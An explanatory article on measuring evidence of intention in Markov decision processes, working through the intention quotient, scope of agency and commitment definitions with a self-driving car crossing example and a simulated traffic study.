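# Intention and responsibility in Markov decision processes

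## What would it mean for a decision process to contain an intention?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Engineers use MDPs to plan robots' routes and to check how safely automated vehicles drive. Computer scientists have also begun to use them to study whether an agent intended what it brought about, a question that philosophers and courts have long asked about people.

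The usual example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The software may have been steering towards the collision, it may have braked too late because its designers were careless, or the pedestrian may have appeared too suddenly for any driver to stop. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) analyze such a crash in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They think it plausible that the maker of a car that harms intentionally should be held to a higher standard than the maker of one that harms through negligence or bad luck. Applying that standard requires a way to tell these cases apart.

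On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the preliminary account of the US accident investigator, the NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Cota-Robles' *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica* (2026) reported Waymo's claims that the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact and that a human driver could not have braked as fast. That defence compares what the car did with what another driver could have done in the same place. Formal work on intention starts from the same kind of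 comparison and quantifies it.

### The crossing

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For a car, a state might include the positions and speeds of the car and a pedestrian, and the condition of the road. A policy assigns an action to each state. A trace is a sequence of states that the agent and its surroundings pass through.

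Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, distinguish two things that affect what happens in a Markov decision process: the agent's choice among actions, and chance. A policy fixes the agent's choices, so only chance is left and every event has a definite probability.

For example, a car might approach a pedestrian through three states, s1, s2 and s3, each closer than the last. In each state, the car can brake or drive on. Two further states, "clear" and "hit", end the process.

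| State | If the car brakes | If the car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | clear 0.9, s2 0.1 | s2 |
| s2 | clear 0.5, s3 0.5 | s3 |
| s3 | clear 0.2, hit 0.8 | hit |

A policy's reachability probability from a given state is the chance that an agent following the policy from that state ever enters a chosen set of target states, here "hit". Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest reachability probabilities from that state across a comparison set, which contains the policies that count as real alternatives.

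Policies can also choose actions at random or depend on everything that has happened so far. This does not change the maximum or minimum probability of reaching a target. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that policies that depend only on the current state and always choose one definite action are enough to attain both.

Probabilistic model checkers usually compute Pmax and Pmin by value iteration. They give each target state the value 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly replace a state's value with the average over its next states, using the action that makes this average highest (for Pmax) or lowest (for Pmin), until the values barely change. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) names two such tools, PRISM and Storm. Value iteration needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but it often outperforms general-purpose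 linear-programming solvers on common benchmarks, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

The crossing has no loops, so a single pass backwards from the end will do. A car that drives on everywhere goes from s1 to s2 to s3 to "hit" with certainty, which makes Pmax equal to 1 in all three states. Pmin takes slightly more work:

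- In s3, driving on gives a collision with probability 1 and braking gives 0.8. Pmin is 0.8.
- In s2, driving on leads to s3, where the probability is at least 0.8. Braking gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Pmin is 0.4.
- In s1, driving on leads to s2 and so to at least 0.4. Braking gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Pmin is 0.04.

These figures are for a comparison set of all eight policies (two actions in each of three states). Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave some policies out of theirs, such as stopping when no other road user is near. If the pedestrian in s1 is still so far away that no sensible driver would brake, excluding the policies that brake there raises Pmin in s1 from 0.04 to 0.4. Choosing the comparison set therefore requires a judgement about what one may fairly expect of a driver.

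Consider three drivers who differ in when they brake. The non-braker never brakes. The late braker brakes only in s3. The early braker brakes from s2 on, but not in s1. The table below gives their probabilities of hitting the pedestrian, with all eight policies allowed in the last two rows.

| | From s1 | From s2 | From s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-braker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late braker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
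| Early braker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pmax | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pmin | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

All three drivers can produce the same trace: s1, s2, s3, hit. The non-braker produces it every time, the late braker with probability 0.8, and the early braker with probability 0.4. Even a driver that brakes at every opportunity produces it with probability 0.04. The trace alone therefore cannot show which driver produced it, let alone what that driver was trying to do. Looking at the action in s3 is not enough either, because the late braker and the early braker both take the best available action there and differ in what they did one state earlier.

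### Three senses of intention, and two grades

"Intended" can mean several things when we ask which of the drivers intended the collision. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) keeps this division. At the crossing, a person who resolves in s1 to run the pedestrian down has an intention for the future, even before acting on it. Pressing the accelerator in s2 is an intentional action, unless the foot slipped. The intention with which the person pressed it might be to hit someone or to get home by six.

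An agent can do something intentionally without having intended beforehand to do it. In Singh's chapter *Intentions*, an agent means to load a photocopier and deliberately picks up one particular ream of paper, though it had not intended beforehand to pick that one.

Harms that the agent foresees but doesn't aim at are harder to classify. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house as his job, knowing that the water is poisoned. Asked why he is poisoning the people inside, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this reply does not mark the poisoning as intentional. The encyclopedia classifies the poisoning in a similar case as intentional, although the pumper neither intended nor desired the harm. So "did it hit the pedestrian intentionally?" and "did it drive on in order to hit the pedestrian?" may have different answers, and philosophers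 disagree about the first even when they agree on every fact.

Formal proposals have to pick one sense of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts and explicitly sets aside the other two senses. Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from a set of states that the agent has committed to reaching, which is closer to an intention for the future. When two such definitions give different results for the same crash, they may simply be measuring different things.

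Jeremy Bentham drew a second distinction, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the links in the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it was not one of those links. Bentham uses the example of Sir Walter Tyrrel, who shot and killed King William II of England on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, knowing he was as likely to kill the king, his intention to kill the king was oblique. If he shot the king out of hatred, or in order to rob the body, the intention was direct. The robbery case counts as direct because the prospect of achieving a means to an end is also a link in the chain.

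Criminal law has since raised the threshold for oblique intent from likelihood to near certainty. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which someone plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, not wishing to kill the passengers but knowing that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Direct intent has no such threshold. An assassin who hits a target from so far away that a hit was improbable still intended to hit it. A high probability of harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for direct intent.

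The crossing model as it stands cannot distinguish direct from oblique intention. Consider two agents that never brake. One was rewarded by its designers for collisions, while the other is rewarded for arriving early and has an internal model that correctly predicts the pedestrian will be hit. If these machines can have intentions at all, the first has a direct intention to hit the pedestrian and the second an oblique one. Yet their policies are identical, and both have a reachability probability of 1 in every state. States, actions and transition probabilities describe what an agent can bring about, but they don't specify which outcome it aims for.

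### Causing, intending and being responsible

Causation is also distinct from intention. Bentham observed that you may intend to touch a man without intending to hurt him, and still hurt him. You may also intend to knock a man down but cause nothing because somebody else runs into him first. When the early braker hits the pedestrian, its decision to drive on in s1 helped cause the collision, since braking there would have cleared the road nine times in ten. But this causal role is only weak evidence that the early braker aimed at a collision.

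Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat responsibility as a judgement that draws on causation, blameworthiness and intention, and they define the last two separately. Under separate definitions, the late braker might deserve blame for waiting until s3 even if it never aimed at anyone. Some accounts of responsibility don't use intention. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, divides responsibility among agents according to how the outcome would have changed had each acted differently.

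### Stored intentions and learned policies

Intention was easy to identify in belief-desire-intention agents, an older family of artificial agents developed by researchers in symbolic AI. These agents derive their decisions from explicit entries for what they believe, what they want and what they have committed to. Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that one can find out whether such an agent meant to cause harm by looking up the intention in its code.

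A learned driver has no separate entry for its intention. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error until it earns a high reward. The resulting policy maps states to actions, such as braking in one state and driving on in another. The reward doesn't fully specify the agent's intentions either, because it gives only the final aim. The agent works out for itself how to achieve that aim, and anything it has learned to use as a means would also count as directly intended.

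Foresight may also be missing. Ashton notes that an investigator can inspect an algorithm's workings, as a jury cannot inspect a defendant's mind, but may find no explicit prediction there. Model-free reinforcement learning, which has produced superhuman players of several games, can select actions without forecasting their results. An investigator trying to establish oblique intent would then not find the foresight it requires.

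Singh had already argued that a theory of intention should not assume that an agent stores and follows plans, because people ascribe intentions to systems whose inner design they do not know. Ward and colleagues apply this objection to machine learning, arguing that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually treat intention as a primitive and are hard to combine with statistical learning.

An investigator can still examine the policy itself, including what it would do in states the car never entered that day. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) claims only to find evidence of intention this way, since an agent that acts at random may by chance behave exactly as an intending one would. At the crossing, tossing a coin once for each state would produce the non-braker's policy one time in eight. The thesis proposes a measure called the intention quotient, which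 depends on where a driver's own probability of a collision lies between Pmin and Pmax.

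## How can a policy show evidence of an intention?

The intention quotient is based on the idea that an agent that intends an outcome has committed to reaching it. A learned policy does not store that commitment the way a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent does, so an investigator has to work out how a committed agent's policy would differ from an uncommitted agent's.

### Why some agents store intentions

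Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why a program might need intentions, using OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS works out a landing order for arriving aircraft while the wind keeps changing. Recalculating the order at every change would use up time it needed for giving instructions, and the wind might change again before it finished, but never recalculating could leave it following an order that no longer worked. Rao and Georgeff therefore have the system store its chosen course of action, which they call its intention, and reconsider it only now and then. The part of OASIS that sequences the aircraft keeps to its order until it believes that all of them have landed or no longer believes that the next one can arrive at its assigned time.

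*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) develops a logic for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. In this logic, a possible world is a tree whose branches are the courses of events open to the agent. The agent considers several trees possible because it does not know everything about its situation. Its goals correspond to some of the branches, and its intentions correspond to the ones among these that it has committed to trying. The agent chooses what to attempt, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds, so an agent can intend something and fail.

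An intention in this logic is therefore a selection among possible futures. Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite Rao and Georgeff but reduce an intention to its target states, leaving out the agent's beliefs and its chosen route. As a result, their notion applies to agents whose beliefs nobody has recorded.

### Translating between intentions and policies

An agent with a complete policy doesn't need to store an intention, because it can look up an action in any state. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) worked out how to translate between MDP agents and belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. They define an intention as a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and an "i-plan" as a sequence of actions chosen to reach that state from a given starting state. An i-plan obeys a policy if the plan and the policy prescribe the same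 action in each state where the agent plans to act.

At the crossing, the plan "drive on, drive on, drive on" follows the non-braker's policy, and "drive on, drive on, brake" follows the late braker's. As with policies, a plan's actions alone do not show which outcome the agent hopes for.

Simari and Parsons prove that, under certain conditions, a BDI agent's i-plans obey an optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected reward. Their first proposition covers a world without chance, in which the agent can see what state it is in. If the BDI agent always picks the intention with the highest reward and then the plan with the highest reward, it takes the same path to the same goal as an agent following the optimal policy, provided the two agents break ties in the same way.

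The second proposition adds chance. Because actions may fail, the agent can no longer just add up the rewards along its planned path and must choose both its intention and its plan to maximize expected reward. The third proposition extends the result to agents that are unsure which state they are in, by treating each probability distribution over states as a state.

These conditions are hard to meet. A typical BDI agent picks an intention before it looks for a plan, so it commits before it knows how much effort success will take or how likely it is. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons (2011) regard this as the reason BDI agents struggle to behave optimally. MDP agents often fall short as well. They compared both kinds of agent on TileWorld, a standard test environment, and found that the MDP agents did consistently better in small worlds,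 but not in worlds too large to solve exactly.

The fourth proposition concerns translating plans into policies. An algorithm gives the steps of a plan increasing values, such as 1, 2 and 3, so that the agent always gains by moving along the plan. Value iteration then spreads these values to the states that the plan does not mention. The resulting policy agrees with the plan wherever the plan applies. However, the policy reflects the BDI agent's intention at only one time, so it may no longer match what the agent does if that intention changes.

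Simari and Parsons describe a procedure that recovers an intention from any policy, even one that isn't optimal. It follows the policy's actions, assuming that each has its most likely result, until it reaches a state whose value is a local maximum. It takes that state to be the intention. The resulting plan obeys the policy, but this doesn't establish whether the plan or the policy is good.

The procedure needs the values of the states as well as the actions. In s3, even a driver that brakes will most likely hit the pedestrian, so following the most likely outcomes to the end would identify "hit" as the intention of a driver doing its best to avoid a collision.

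Cano Córdoba and colleagues object that Simari and Parsons's mapping between intentions and policies holds only for optimal policies. Simari and Parsons's extraction procedure is not limited in this way, but it does not measure how hard an agent was trying to reach a state. An investigator needs that measure when an agent pursues its target imperfectly.

### From the best policy to a score

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start with an agent that knows everything about its environment. If such an agent intends to reach a target set of states, its policy must have the highest possible probability of reaching that set, Pmax, from every state. This is a special case of maximizing expected reward, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the target, however long that takes, and nothing otherwise.

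In the 2023 paper, a maximal probability is a necessary condition for an intention. Cano Córdoba's thesis makes it sufficient as well. Read literally, this stronger version has the odd consequence that every driver at the crossing intends the encounter to end, because every driver ends up in either "clear" or "hit" with probability 1. Rao and Georgeff designed their logic to avoid this kind of result. In their logic, an agent can believe that the sun will inevitably rise without intending it to.

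The 2023 definition for agents with perfect information is also very strict about agents that fall short. Any policy below the maximum shows "evidence of non-intentional behavior". From s1, the late braker is twenty times as likely to hit the pedestrian as a driver that brakes at every opportunity, yet the definition puts both in the same class. The thesis drops this clause and gives three reasons why an agent that intends an outcome may still have a suboptimal policy:

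- Its training stopped too early. A car that its designers rewarded for collisions might brake in s3 simply because it had rarely reached s3 during training.
- It has several goals. A driver who wants to hit the pedestrian may also want to protect the car.
- Its designers trained it in a model that differs from the real environment, for instance one where the road is less slippery.

All three can equally explain why a driver that wants to avoid a collision fails to avoid it as well as possible. A gap between the agent and the best policy therefore needs a measure, which the intention quotient provides. For a state s and a policy π, it is

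intention quotient = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin),

where Pπ is the probability that the agent reaches the target from s if it follows π. The quotient is 1 for an agent that does everything it can to reach the target and 0 for one that does everything it can to avoid it. The denominator, Pmax − Pmin, is the scope of agency.

Scope of agency also roughly measures how strong the quotient is as evidence of intention. If it is close to zero, the outcome would have been about equally likely whatever the agent did, so even a quotient of 1 is weak evidence. The end of the encounter is inevitable, so its scope of agency is zero and no agent gets a score for it. The thesis calls scope of agency the confidence level of the assessment, but it isn't a statistical confidence level and doesn't give the probability that the assessment is right.

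To score a whole trace, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients of its states and weight each by its scope of agency. States in which more was at stake count for more. The weights cancel the denominators, which leaves a simpler formula:

trace quotient = sum of (Pπ − Pmin) / sum of (Pmax − Pmin).

The trace's scope of agency is the plain average of the scope of agency at its states. The thesis extends both averages to any set of states, such as those within a certain distance of a wall that a car might hit.

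### The drivers' scores

At the crossing, Pmax is 1 in all three states, and Pmin is 0.04 in s1, 0.4 in s2 and 0.8 in s3. The scope of agency, Pmax − Pmin, is therefore 0.96, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The late braker's probability of a collision is 0.8 in every state, so its quotient in s1 is (0.8 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.79. The quotient is zero in s3, because braking there gives the lowest collision probability any driver can achieve.

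The table gives the quotients for the trace s1, s2, s3, leaving out "hit" for now. It includes a driver that tosses a coin in each state to decide whether to brake.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-braker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late braker | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Early braker | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

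The weights matter most for the late braker. An unweighted average of its three quotients would be 0.49, but s3 has only about 11 percent of the total weight, so braking there lowers the score only a little. This seems reasonable, since braking at s3 could prevent only one collision in five.

A quotient depends on the whole policy from a state onwards, so it can differ between drivers that take the same action in that state. The late braker and the early braker both drive on in s1, but the early braker's quotient there is less than half the late braker's because the early braker will brake in the next state.

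Three thresholds turn the scores into a verdict, one for scope of agency and an upper and a lower one for the quotient. If the trace has enough agency, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, and one at or below the lower threshold is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Otherwise, there is not enough evidence for either conclusion. In their traffic experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the agency threshold at 0.5 and the quotient thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75. The thesis calls these values reasonable but arbitrary and says that the parties should ideally agree on them in advance.

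With these thresholds, the non-braker shows evidence of intending the collision. The early braker and the driver that always brakes show evidence of not intending it. The late braker and the coin-tosser fall in between. The late braker's 0.66 could come from a badly trained attacker or from a commuter who pays attention too late.

A low score for reaching an outcome is hard to interpret as simply "non-intentional", because it is also a high score for avoiding that outcome. The thesis proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an outcome is always 1 minus its quotient for reaching it. This holds because the probability of never reaching the target is 1 minus the probability of reaching it, so the policy that is worst at reaching it is also the best at avoiding it. The early braker therefore scores 0.80 for avoiding the pedestrian, which counts as evidence that it intended to avoid them.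 But a driver can lack an intention to hit someone without intending to avoid them, for example if it brakes from s2 onwards to stop at a bakery.

### Where the trace begins and ends

In the state "hit", the collision has already happened, so Pmax and Pmin are both 1. The scope of agency is therefore zero, and the quotient is zero divided by zero. The trace quotient is still defined with the simplified formula, because "hit" adds nothing to either sum.

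The average scope of agency over s1, s2 and s3 is 1.76 / 3, or about 0.59. Including "hit" lowers it to 1.76 / 4, or 0.44. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so even the non-braker no longer shows enough evidence of intention.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues don't settle which figure to use. Their formal setting requires the trace to end in a target state, which would mean counting "hit". Their example of a car accident describes the trace as the sequence of states before the collision, which would mean leaving "hit" out. The choice decides the verdict here, but it matters less for long traces, since one extra state has little effect on the average.

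The start of the trace can matter just as much. Suppose the recording begins four states earlier, on a stretch of road where the driver has nothing to decide and each state always leads to the next. The best and worst possible outcomes from each of these states are the same as from s1, so each has a scope of agency of 0.96. The late braker's quotient in each is 0.79. Adding these four states to the trace raises its trace quotient from 0.66 to exactly 0.75, and the average agency is 0.70 even with "hit" included. The late braker now shows evidence of intending the collision, although its behaviour has not changed.

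This happens because scope of agency depends on every choice the agent has yet to make, including those in later states. The four extra states have no choices of their own but inherit the importance of s1, so s1 in effect counts five times.

One remedy would be to count only the states where the agent's available actions lead to different probabilities. At the crossing, this would exclude the empty stretch of road and "hit", leaving an average agency of 0.59 and a quotient of 0.66 for the late braker. This wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a model that divided s1 into several moments of real choice would still give that part of the approach more weight.

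### Commitment over time

An average also ignores the order of events. A driver that pursues the pedestrian and then gives up can have the same score as one that starts late and then persists. Yet persistence was the original reason for storing intentions, and it is central to Cohen and Levesque's theory in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which explains commitment by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

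*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) gives the formal definition. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true later, believes that it is not true now, and will not drop the goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Requiring this belief excludes accidental actions.

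Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing success is possible. An open-minded agent can also give up because it no longer has the goal.

Few later theories built directly on Cohen and Levesque's definition. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) calls their approach rather complicated and reports that later BDI logics treated intention as a basic notion instead. Singh raised a more serious objection. As Creel and colleagues explain it, the theory allows an agent's persistent goal to come true, even if it was improbable, without the agent ever acting on it. They respond by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

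The intention quotient does not have this problem, because it depends on how the agent's actions affect the probability of the outcome. If they make no difference, the scope of agency is zero. The quotient has the reverse of the weakness Singh found, because it leaves out the agent's beliefs, on which Cohen and Levesque's definition relies.

In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested only that one could read the quotient as a measure of commitment. The thesis adds a definition of commitment. Here, a state is "open" if the outcome is still feasible and not yet assured, which means that Pmax is above a small number δ and Pmin is below 1 − δ. An agent is committed to an outcome along a trace if, from some point in the trace onward, its quotient is at or above another threshold in every open state.

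This closely resembles single-minded commitment, with probabilities in place of beliefs. When Pmax is close to 0, the agent may give up, as it may under Cohen and Levesque's definition when it believes the goal is impossible. When Pmin is close to 1, the agent may turn to something else because the outcome no longer depends on what it does, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent would have to believe the goal had already been achieved.

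Using probabilities instead of beliefs can change the verdict. Suppose a driver is chasing a pedestrian and stops because a faulty sensor reports that the pedestrian has gone for good. Cohen and Levesque would allow the driver to drop the goal without casting doubt on its earlier commitment. But in the investigator's model the pedestrian is still there and the state is still open, so the driver's low quotient counts as evidence against its commitment.

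The two accounts also differ if a goal that seemed hopeless becomes feasible again. Cohen and Levesque's agent has dropped the goal and need not take it up again. Under the thesis's definition, the agent must resume pursuing the goal to count as having been committed to it since before the interruption.

### A flaw in the definition, and how to repair it

As printed, the definition is too easy to satisfy. It requires only that the quotient be high in every open state from some point in the trace onward, and that point can be the last state. If the trace ends in "hit", the last state isn't open, because the collision is already certain. The condition then holds automatically, because there are no open states to check. Even a driver that brakes at every opportunity counts as committed to hitting the pedestrian if it still hits them.

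A trace that ends in "clear" also passes, because a collision has become impossible and so the last state again isn't open. Reducing δ to zero, the stricter version in the thesis, doesn't help, because the outcome is completely settled in both final states.

The simplest fix is to require commitment to begin in an open state. With δ at 0.1 and a quotient threshold of 0.75, all three states before the collision are open. The non-braker still passes, but the late braker, the early braker and the driver that always brakes now fail because each has a quotient of zero in s3.

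But this makes the last open state decisive. Consider a driver that brakes in s1 and s2 and then drives on in s3. Its quotients are about 0.01, 0.17 and 1, so it counts as committed from s3 onwards. Its trace quotient is only 0.18, which is evidence of *non*-intentional behaviour if "hit" is left out of the average agency. The two results are compatible if the driver changed its mind at the last moment, but a single state is weak evidence of persistence. Reporting when the commitment began would be more informative, which is s1 for the non-braker and s3 for this driver.

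The late braker raises the opposite difficulty. In the thesis, an agent that stays close to Pmax for most of a trace and moves towards Pmin only in the final state has done too little, too late to be exonerated. The late braker behaves much like that agent, but because of what it does in s3, it doesn't count as committed under the repaired definition. If δ is raised to 0.25, a collision counts as already assured in s3, where Pmin is 0.8, so only s1 and s2 matter. The late braker then counts as committed if the quotient threshold is 0.65, but not if it is 0.75. Whether a late attempt to brake cancels a commitment therefore depends on the values chosen for δ and the quotient threshold.

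A more thorough repair could follow Rao and Georgeff's logic, in which the conditions for commitment apply to every possible future, whereas the thesis checks only the one that occurred. An investigator could pick an open state on the trace and require a high quotient in every open state the agent might reach from there under its policy. States the agent is very unlikely to reach could count for less, because an agent with limited training may behave erratically in them.

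At the crossing, this gives the same results as the simpler repair, since every path to a collision passes through s2 and s3. The choice between them would matter in a model where the pedestrian could step back onto the pavement. A merely inattentive driver would then carry on down the road, while one committed to a collision might mount the kerb. The recorded trace contains no state in which the pedestrian has stepped back, so the investigator would have to examine what the policy does in such a state.

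## Can the method tell a deliberate collision from an accident?

The trace of a crash often contains too little evidence for a verdict. The late braker's quotient of 0.66 lies between the two thresholds, and on an icy road the scope of agency may be too low for any verdict. For such cases, Cano Córdoba and colleagues extend the analysis to counterfactual scenarios, which are variations on what happened. Their procedure has four steps:

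1. Compute the scope of agency and the intention quotient of the observed trace.
2. Stop with a verdict if the agency reaches its threshold and the quotient is either high enough or low enough.
3. Otherwise, generate a fixed number of counterfactual traces. Average the agency and the quotient over these and the observed trace, and apply the same thresholds to the averages.
4. If there is still no verdict, add another batch and repeat, up to a limit set by the user.

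Cano Córdoba and colleagues explain in a poster that the method combines two kinds of counterfactual question. Pmax and Pmin show what the agent could have done differently in the same situation, and the counterfactual traces show how it would have behaved in other situations.

### Three ways to vary a crash

The most laborious way to generate counterfactual traces is to rely on a human expert, who might ask what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road had been in a different condition. Someone then has to translate each question into a trace in the model.

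Another way is to change some of the variables that make up a state, such as positions, speeds and the slipperiness of the road. An expert chooses the variables and how far each may change, and a program generates the variations. The 2023 paper changes what it calls "integral" variables, such as the car's position and speed. But its formula gives each of these variables a single value for the whole trace, so the car would never move.

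Cano Córdoba's thesis corrects the definition by swapping the labels. The integral variables now keep their original sequence of values, while "peripheral" ones, such as the amount of water on the road, take new values that stay constant throughout. The car and the pedestrian therefore make the same movements under slightly different conditions. For example, removing a parked truck from the scene shows whether a driver that had reached this point at this speed would still be likely to hit the pedestrian if it could see them clearly.

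The third way relies least on expert judgement. It accepts any possible trace whose states all lie within a set distance of the corresponding states in the observed trace. If the model has no natural measure of distance, one can use a bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close mainly if actions have similar effects in them. These distances take a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain to a user why two particular states count as close.

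### The traffic study

To test the method, Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated a car on a 60-metre road with a crosswalk. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. At each step the pedestrian moves one metre or stands still, and is more likely to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and on a slippery stretch of road braking and accelerating may have no effect. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. The comparison set leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

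The definition of a collision seems to contain a mistake. Both the published paper and the thesis count a collision whenever the car is within 5 metres of the pedestrian along the road *or* across it. This definition would count a car as hitting a pedestrian 50 metres ahead in its lane. The intended word is presumably "and", but even then the definition would cover a ten-metre square around the pedestrian, which includes near misses.

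The researchers built three drivers by hand. The attacker heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance. The reckless driver goes as fast as possible with little or no regard for the pedestrian, and the cautious driver drives safely. The researchers also made the observed trace by hand, and it ends in a collision.

For the attacker, this trace gave a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18. The agency was far below its threshold of 0.5, and the quotient also narrowly missed the upper threshold of 0.75. The researchers therefore generated counterfactual traces in batches of five, drawing values uniformly from these ranges:

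| Variable | Observed trace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch (m) | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| End of the slippery stretch (m) | 45 | 35 to 55 |
| Slipperiness (1 = not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 = fully cautious, 1 = total disregard) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | yes | yes or no |

The attacker's scores rose with each batch. Apart from those for the observed trace alone, the figures below are averages over five runs.

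| Traces, including the observed one | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Scope of agency | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, both averages passed their thresholds, and the analysis found evidence that the attacker intended to hit the pedestrian. It took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

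Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared all three drivers. The attacker's figures differ slightly from those above, probably because they come from a single run.

| Driver | Traces | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless driver | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious driver | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intention |

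The case of the reckless driver was still undecided when the procedure reached its limit of 100 traces. The driver's quotient seemed to be settling near 0.53, so more traces would probably not have helped.

The comparison supports using counterfactual traces. On the observed trace, the three drivers' collision probabilities were too similar to tell the drivers apart with any confidence. A single counterfactual trace with high agency was enough to separate them. Agency was generally high when the road was less slippery and the truck was gone, because the driver's choices then made more difference.

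### Recklessness and intent

The thesis suggests that mid-range quotients, especially in counterfactual traces, can indicate recklessness or negligence. An attacker would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, while a reckless driver would not adapt to the pedestrian at all.

The method can distinguish recklessness from intent only when causing the harm takes more than indifference. At the crossing from the earlier sections, the pedestrian stays in the car's path, so driving straight on is the surest way to hit them. A car that doesn't brake therefore has a quotient of 1 even if it is merely ignoring the pedestrian. In the traffic study, the pedestrian moves around, so a driver that wants to hit them has to time its approach.

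A middling score can also have other causes, such as an attacker's poor training. According to the thesis, a faulty car may score high and look like an intentional one, for instance if it speeds because it misreads 30 km/h signs as 80.

The scores match how the researchers designed the three drivers, but the same team also designed the road, the crash and the ranges of variation. Cano Córdoba says that the experiment only illustrates the method, and that a more thorough validation would compare its scores with people's judgements of what various agents intended. It would also be useful to run a blind test, in which one team trains drivers with different goals and another tries to identify the attackers without knowing how they were trained.

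Such tests could also help in choosing thresholds. If the upper threshold had been 0.5, the reckless driver would have counted as showing evidence of intention. The thesis proposes adapting the thresholds to the standard of evidence, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil cases. But a quotient of 0.75 does not mean there is a 75 percent probability that the agent intended the outcome. Without a record of how often attackers and other drivers reach a given score, there is no principled way to match a threshold to "beyond a reasonable doubt".

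### Stopping at the first verdict

The procedure checks the averages after every batch and stops as soon as they support a verdict. Checking repeatedly can produce false positives, because a chance fluctuation may end the analysis before further traces correct it.

For example, suppose a driver has a quotient of 1 in 60 percent of counterfactual traces and 0 in the rest, and all the traces have the same high agency. The long-run average is 0.6, so the result should be inconclusive. Ignoring the observed trace for simplicity, the first batch of five would still show evidence of intention if at least four traces had a quotient of 1, which has a probability of about 34 percent. If the investigator analyzed 100 traces before checking the average, the probability of the same mistake would be about 0.1 percent.

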